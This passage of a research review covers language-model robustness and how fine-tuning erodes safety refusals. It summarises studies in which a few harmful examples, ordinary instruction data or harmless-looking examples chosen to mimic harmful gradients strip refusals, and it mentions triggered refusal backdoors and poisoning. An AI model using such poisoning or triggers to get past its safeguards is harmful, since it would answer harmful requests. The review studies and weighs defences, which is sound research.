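The LSTM and BERT scores differ by two points on the familiar reviews but by 24 on the unfamiliar ones. How much the sources differ also matters. BERT did well when trained on one kind of clothing review and tested on another, but badly when trained on reviews of baby clothes and tested on reviews of music.

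The team suggests that diverse pretraining data improves robustness, since RoBERTa had more pretraining data than the large version of BERT and was more robust. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The amount of text can't fully explain robustness either, because BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens, while GloVe, a set of word vectors used in some of the less robust models, was trained on about 840 billion.

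### Current models and narrow fine-tuning

Newer models still lose accuracy on altered inputs, even without fine-tuning. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports that heavy typing errors in French inputs lowered the accuracy of six models by between 0.89 and 4.02 percentage points. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that commercial frontier models lose about as much accuracy as open-weight ones when the wording of a prompt changes. High accuracy on clean inputs does not guarantee robustness. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting users' requests. Qwen2-7B had the highest accuracy on clean inputs, but it lost nearly nine times as much accuracy to typing errors as Qwen2.5-7B did.

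Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can add to such losses. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning two Qwen3 models to detect false statements, using 5,000 pairs of examples. The models improved on the study's own test and on other Chinese text, but got worse on English text and on records of agents' actions. In *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026), fine-tuning on a small set of mathematics problems likewise raised accuracy on similar problems but lowered it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

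A model can also learn a rule that works only within the range of its training data. In *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026), Qwen3-4B learned to process strings of nested brackets from 10,000 examples, none longer than 40 symbols. Its accuracy was high at those lengths but fell to nearly 50% on strings of 20,480 symbols. Ten thousand examples is a fair number for such a simple task, so the limited range of lengths is a more likely cause than the number of examples.

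But narrow fine-tuning doesn't always reduce robustness. *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical tasks, and their scores on six unseen datasets rose by 3.9 to 11.9 points. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) found that fine-tuning on film reviews with one prompt wording made small models less sensitive to other wordings. A model that starts out poor at a task has more room to improve with fine-tuning and less performance to lose. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about fine-tuned models partly because they used different methods to attach the new task to the model.

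A small fine-tuning set can even work better than a large one. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) found that Llama 3 models did best on factual questions after fine-tuning on 240 examples, and did close to their worst after 1,920. None of these studies of current models included poisoned data, so they can't show whether poison harms robustness more when the training set is narrow.

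### Refusals after harmful and ordinary fine-tuning

The second kind of robustness, refusing harmful requests, can disappear after very little training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, two chat models that refused almost all harmful requests. They sent each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, the most harmful, before and after fine-tuning. The starting rates differ because the team used a different system prompt with each dataset.

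| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% to 87.0% | 0.3% to 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

Training Llama on ten harmful examples took only five updates to the weights. Alpaca and Dolly, ordinary datasets not meant to weaken refusals, had a smaller effect even though they contain thousands of examples. The fine-tuned models complied more often with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with requests in other categories. An average over all categories would partly hide this difference.

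Both models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models with 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. They trained each version on 1,600 harmless examples from one of five datasets. In 84 of the 138, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the worst case, a version of Ministral-8B answered 91.7% of them, up from 24.3% before fine-tuning.

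### Few, uniform and harmful examples

When a small, uniform set of harmful examples removes a model's refusals, the cause could be the set's size, its uniformity, or its harmful content. Separating these possibilities takes three different experiments.

| Possible cause | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | The number of examples | Their kind and the number of updates |
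| Uniform examples | How much the examples differ from each other | Their number and harmfulness |
| Harmful examples | How many of the examples are harmful | The total number and the subjects |

Qi and colleagues varied the number of harmful examples, but they made five passes over every set, so training on the larger sets also involved more updates. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 100 made little difference for GPT-3.5 but a large difference for Llama. Every example in these sets was harmful, so the results don't show what effect ten harmful examples would have if mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones.

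Training on fewer ordinary examples seems to weaken refusals less. Cao and colleagues followed some of the runs that ended with weakened refusals. After 25 of the 200 updates, when the models had seen 200 examples, the share of harmful requests they answered had risen by a median of 9 percentage points, compared with 22 at the end. Training once on 200 examples would therefore probably weaken refusals less than training once on 1,600. Repeating the small set many times could remove this advantage, although Qi and colleagues found that extra passes over Alpaca did not necessarily make a model more harmful.

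The evidence on whether uniform fine-tuning data weakens safety training is mixed. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters of similar examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. This did 15.7% more damage than fine-tuning on 100 examples chosen for their resemblance to harmful data. The team concludes that uniform data leads to overfitting, which weakens the model's safety training. But the list format itself could be the cause. A fairer test would compare several uniform clusters with a varied set of the same size.

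When Cao and colleagues held the number of examples fixed, the more uniform datasets usually did less harm. Alpaca, which covers many tasks, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, and Dolly did so in 18 of 21. Two datasets with a single type of task, school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, left refusals nearly intact in every model except OLMo-2-13B, where the share of harmful requests answered rose by 23 to 35 points after training on the mathematics problems. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found a substantial loss of safety in Llama-3.1-8B after training on the same mathematics dataset, while Cao and colleagues found none in that model. The two studies may have trained it for different lengths of time. Random variation is also large, since runs that differed only in random seed were up to 26 points apart.

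Drawing the answers from more varied sources doesn't reliably help either. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, kept the questions the same but took the answers from one model, several models or people. They tested Llama models with prompts designed to get around refusals, and counted the answers that were both harmful and high-quality. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the version trained on a single model's answers produced 36.3% of these, compared with the 25% expected if all four versions had produced equal numbers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, answers from several sources became more dangerous as the source models got larger. Schaffelder and Gatt caution that their sources also differed in style and safety training, so they can't attribute the results to diversity alone.

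Harmful content has the clearest effect. *GradShield* (2026) describes sets of exactly 1,000 examples in which the harmful share ranged from 10% to 90%. At 90%, attacks on the undefended model succeeded 97% of the time. Because the sets were all the same size, size can't explain the effect. But the number of harmful examples rose with their share, so this design can't separate the effect of one from the other.

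Qi and colleagues came closer to doing so. They kept 100 harmful examples and added refusals of other harmful requests.

| Refusals added to 100 harmful examples | Answers with the worst score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91.8% |
| 10 | 72.1% |
| 50 | 26.4% |
| 100 | 23.0% |

Clean examples that directly contradict the harmful ones can therefore dilute their effect, even when the number of harmful examples stays the same. Souly and colleagues did not test this with their refusal backdoors. Dilution was much less effective when the harmful examples contained a trigger. With 100 harmful and 100 clean examples, GPT-3.5 gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests but 63.3% of those with the trigger. As with conditional misalignment, the clean examples mostly taught the model to suppress the behaviour when the trigger was absent.

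Fine-tuning on examples that look harmless can weaken refusals. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues with two sets of 100 harmless examples. A random set led to an attack success rate of 13%, compared with more than 70% for a set chosen because its effect on the weights resembled that of harmful data. *DataShield* (2026) repeats the comparison with sets of 1,000 and newer models. After training on the examples ranked as safest, models were safer than before fine-tuning. In each study, the sets were equal in size and free of openly harmful content, so neither size nor openly harmful content can explain the difference.

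One explanation for the loss of refusals is that the training data contains ordinary answers to harmless requests the model would previously have refused. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that such examples can teach a model to refuse less in general. The effect was weak when the requests shared a distinctive superficial feature, because the model could learn to answer only requests with that feature. A filter for harmful text would pass all these harmless examples.

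### The safety data that came before

How well refusals survive fine-tuning also depends on the safety data used to train them. Developers rarely publish this data, so Hsiung and colleagues built their own chat models from the pretrained Llama 2. They used 52,000 ordinary conversations and up to 7,774 safety examples, in which the model answers harmful prompts safely. For the smaller safety sets, they chose the examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data, the least similar ones, or a random selection. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca. The table gives the share of unsafe answers from the 7-billion-parameter model.

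| Safety examples | Before Alpaca | After Alpaca, most similar | After Alpaca, random | After Alpaca, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 22% | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 5,000 | About 7% | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |

With all 7,774 safety examples, the share rose from 3.3% to 32.3%. A larger safety set therefore left the model safer after fine-tuning, mainly because the model was safer to begin with. The share rose by 24 to 38 percentage points in every case, with no clear relation to the size of the safety set.

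Hsiung and colleagues conclude that safety training lasts longer when it differs from the later fine-tuning data. They suggest that refusals learned from a narrow range of examples fail when fine-tuning covers the same range. The least similar set did best in most comparisons, and with ordinary fine-tuning data its advantage over the most similar set reached 10.3 points in a 13-billion-parameter model. But in the table, the random set of 1,000 did worse than the most similar one, and when the team fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on 100 openly harmful examples, the least similar set of 5,000 did worst, at 69.7% against 67.0%. The scores are multiples of a third of a point, which implies about 300 test prompts, so a single difference of five points could easily be due to chance.

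A developer can change the similarity only by knowing the later task in advance or by choosing among several models. Adding safety examples during fine-tuning is simpler and had a larger effect. When safety examples made up 3% of the Alpaca data, the share of unsafe answers in the best 5,000-example model fell from 39.7% to 17.3%.

### Forgetting and poisoning

One could object that much of this is forgetting, not poisoning. A model forgets when training on one thing makes it lose something it learned earlier, and this can happen without any bad data. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), ordinary training on medical questions lowered a Qwen3 model's accuracy on mathematics problems by 32.5 points. This suggests that a model can lose its refusals in the same way.

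Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes of the damage from ordinary data, forgetting and a conflict between being helpful and being harmless, but tested neither. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and counters it with a small number of safety examples from varied categories. The effect of training order also fits the forgetting explanation. In a study by Ung and colleagues, cited in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), models lost more safety when task training came after safety training than when it came before.

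Cao and colleagues tested one version of the explanation directly, by asking whether fine-tuned models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise harmful requests from each original model's internal activations.
2. They kept the probe fixed and applied it to every fine-tuned version of that model.
3. They read the activations at two points: at the end of the user's request, and just before the model begins its answer.

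At the end of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 versions, including those that answered most harmful requests. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but the distinction had less influence on how they began their answers.

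This suggests that the models did not lose the distinction. They may still have stopped acting on it, which many people would also call forgetting. A probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. On requests from sources not used to train the probe, the separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% in the versions with weakened refusals, so the distinction may have been partly lost.

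Poisoning can work through forgetting, because what makes something poisoning is who changed the data and why, not how the behaviour disappears. A developer whose model loses some refusals after fine-tuning on Alpaca is not a victim of poisoning. If an attacker contributed 100 harmless-looking examples chosen to weaken refusals, that would be poisoning, even if the examples worked entirely through forgetting.

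Bowen and colleagues also trained models on clean datasets of the same size, which shows how much damage forgetting does alone. Qi and colleagues had no such control, but forgetting probably doesn't explain the effect of their harmful examples. Ten of them raised GPT-3.5's rate of the worst answers by 87 percentage points, while the entire Alpaca dataset raised it by 26.

A remedy's success can't show which of the two occurred. Adding refusals to the training data reduced the damage from 100 harmful examples and also the damage from Alpaca, which fell from 31.8% to about 20%. It didn't restore GPT-3.5's original safety in either case.
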